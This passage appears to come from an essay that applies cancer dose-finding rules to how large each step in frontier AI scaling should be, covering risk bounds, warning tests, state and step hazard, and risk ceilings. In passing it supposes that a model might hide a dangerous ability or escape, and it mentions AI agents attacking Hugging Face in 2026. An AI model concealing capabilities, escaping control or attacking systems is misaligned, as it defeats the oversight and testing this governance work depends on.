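Real forecasts can supply such a distribution. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model to check the forecast against. If that ability had been the danger, a 5 percent limit on the chance of reaching it would have allowed a model of up to 250 billion parameters, about 3.6 times as large as the existing one.

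In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a forecast before each training run, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and did not limit the size of the runs.

A good warning test can reduce the risk more than smaller steps can. Suppose a test should trigger once a model is within 6x of the threshold, and the latest model has not triggered it. If the test misses one such model in ten, the chance that a 4x step crosses the threshold falls from 21 to 3 percent. If it misses half of them, the chance is 13 percent. Without any test, a 2x step would have an 8 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

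### Treatable toxicity and irreversible catastrophe

A 25 percent bound, which counts an overdose as three times as bad as an equal underdose, suits toxicity that doctors can treat. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that investigators set a lower target toxicity rate when the toxicity threatens life. Doctors can lower the next dose after a treatable DLT, but an irreversible AI catastrophe would leave no next training step to correct.

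By the same formula, a 1 percent bound means overshoot is 99 times as bad as an equal undershoot. The AI Futures Project gives, as an example, a cap of 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. It contrasts this with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and calls its own figure "enormously high", but thinks companies might find even 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve. Its proposal relies on outside experts to assess risk in advance, because evaluating a failure afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible.

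A defender of the 25 percent bound can reply that crossing a danger threshold is not itself a catastrophe. If 4 percent of crossings led to one, a 25 percent chance of crossing would carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. This argument is fair for an ability that testers can find quickly and developers can contain, for instance by locking down the model. It is much weaker if the model could hide the ability or escape. Nobody has measured how often crossings would lead to catastrophe, and several such steps would add up to a substantial risk.

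### The case for larger steps

With an efficacy-toxicity design, a developer would estimate the benefits as well as the harms of each possible step, put both on one scale, and choose the step with the best balance. If the benefits levelled off, the best step might be small even when a larger one was safe. But many people exposed to an AI model's risks, unlike patients in a cancer trial, may have little to gain from it.

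Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Under one policy that puts safety research first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. Gan does not convert one result into the other. The loss looks small for that reduction in risk, but the 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the reduction depends on how productive safety research is.

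Gan also gives a reason to avoid many small steps. Models already in use carry a danger that builds up each month, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger model carries a separate danger, step hazard, which grows with the gain in capability. Going slowly adds months of state hazard and does not by itself change step hazard.

Suppose a developer wants to reach 16 times its present effective compute, the tests for each step take a month, and existing models carry a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe a month. Four 2x steps take two months longer than two 4x steps, which adds about 1 percentage point of risk. The smaller steps are worthwhile only if the extra tests, or the safety research done in those two months, remove more risk than that.

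Small steps also give weaker evidence. In the earlier example with 2 and 6 tasks solved, a 1.5x step would raise the expected score from 6 to about 8 percent, which a 100-task test could not reliably detect. A 4x step would raise it to 17 percent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing capacity keeps growing while a developer pauses between steps, so the developer reaches each later capability level with more compute. If capacity doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for a year and then uses all its compute in the next run takes a 4x step. Under Gan's preferred policy, the developer instead repeats the original pace with a smaller share of its compute and uses the rest for safety research.

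*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI but accepts that the trade-offs could count against particular restraints as people learn more. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) say that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because later models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

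### Why a step rule may still need a ceiling

Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to a general argument for a step rule. In their model, a regulator cannot see everything a company knows about a technology that may turn out good or bad. People learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting, and scaling up is irreversible. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps growth in each period and is updated with new information, gives the best worst-case guarantee.

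The proof relies on how companies respond to the limit. A company that goes slower than the limit can still stop if bad news arrives, and this caution also benefits the public. A company that wants to go faster is held to it. Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be.

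The main objection to relying on steps alone is that they limit how fast scaling goes but not how far. In the worked example, a developer could stay within a 25 percent bound four times and still be more likely than not to cross the threshold. A monthly risk cap has the same problem, because three companies that each incur a 1 percent risk every month for 17 months create a total risk of about 40 percent.

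A developer could apply the bound to the whole path instead of to each step. With a 5 percent bound, it could then go no further than 1.5x in total, however many steps it took, until better tests or safeguards changed the odds. Cancer trials often have a similar ceiling, the highest planned dose.

Setting an AI ceiling is hard. *AI breakout time* lists options including freezing development at the present frontier, banning progress past a defined dangerous capability and capping the compute in any one run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a compute threshold is at best a first filter, because small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. Risk thresholds, which it describes as limits on the likelihood and size of a harm, would be closer to a true ceiling but are harder to measure.

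A ceiling on risk may also conflict with a limit on delay. Without further safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If all compute went to safety, reducing the danger to the ceiling would take at least 17 months at the expected rate of progress. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as expected, no policy could meet both the ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay.

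Some proposals combine a tax with a hard limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, supports a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research, with a progressive tax below it.

A developer could combine the dose-finding rules in a similar way:

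1. Set a ceiling that no model may pass until the matching safeguards are ready.
2. Find the largest step that keeps the chance of crossing the danger threshold within the bound.
3. Reduce the step if it exceeds the gap between the warning and the threshold, or the distance that forecasts can reliably cover.
4. After a warning, take no larger step until new tests explain it.
5. Weigh benefits only among the steps that remain.

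Suppose the bound is 5 percent, the warning gap is 6x and forecasts are reliable up to 2x. If the threshold is a median 10x away, the bound limits the step to 1.5x, the smallest of the three limits. If the threshold is a median 100x away, the bound would allow a 15x step, but the forecast limit would keep it to 2x.
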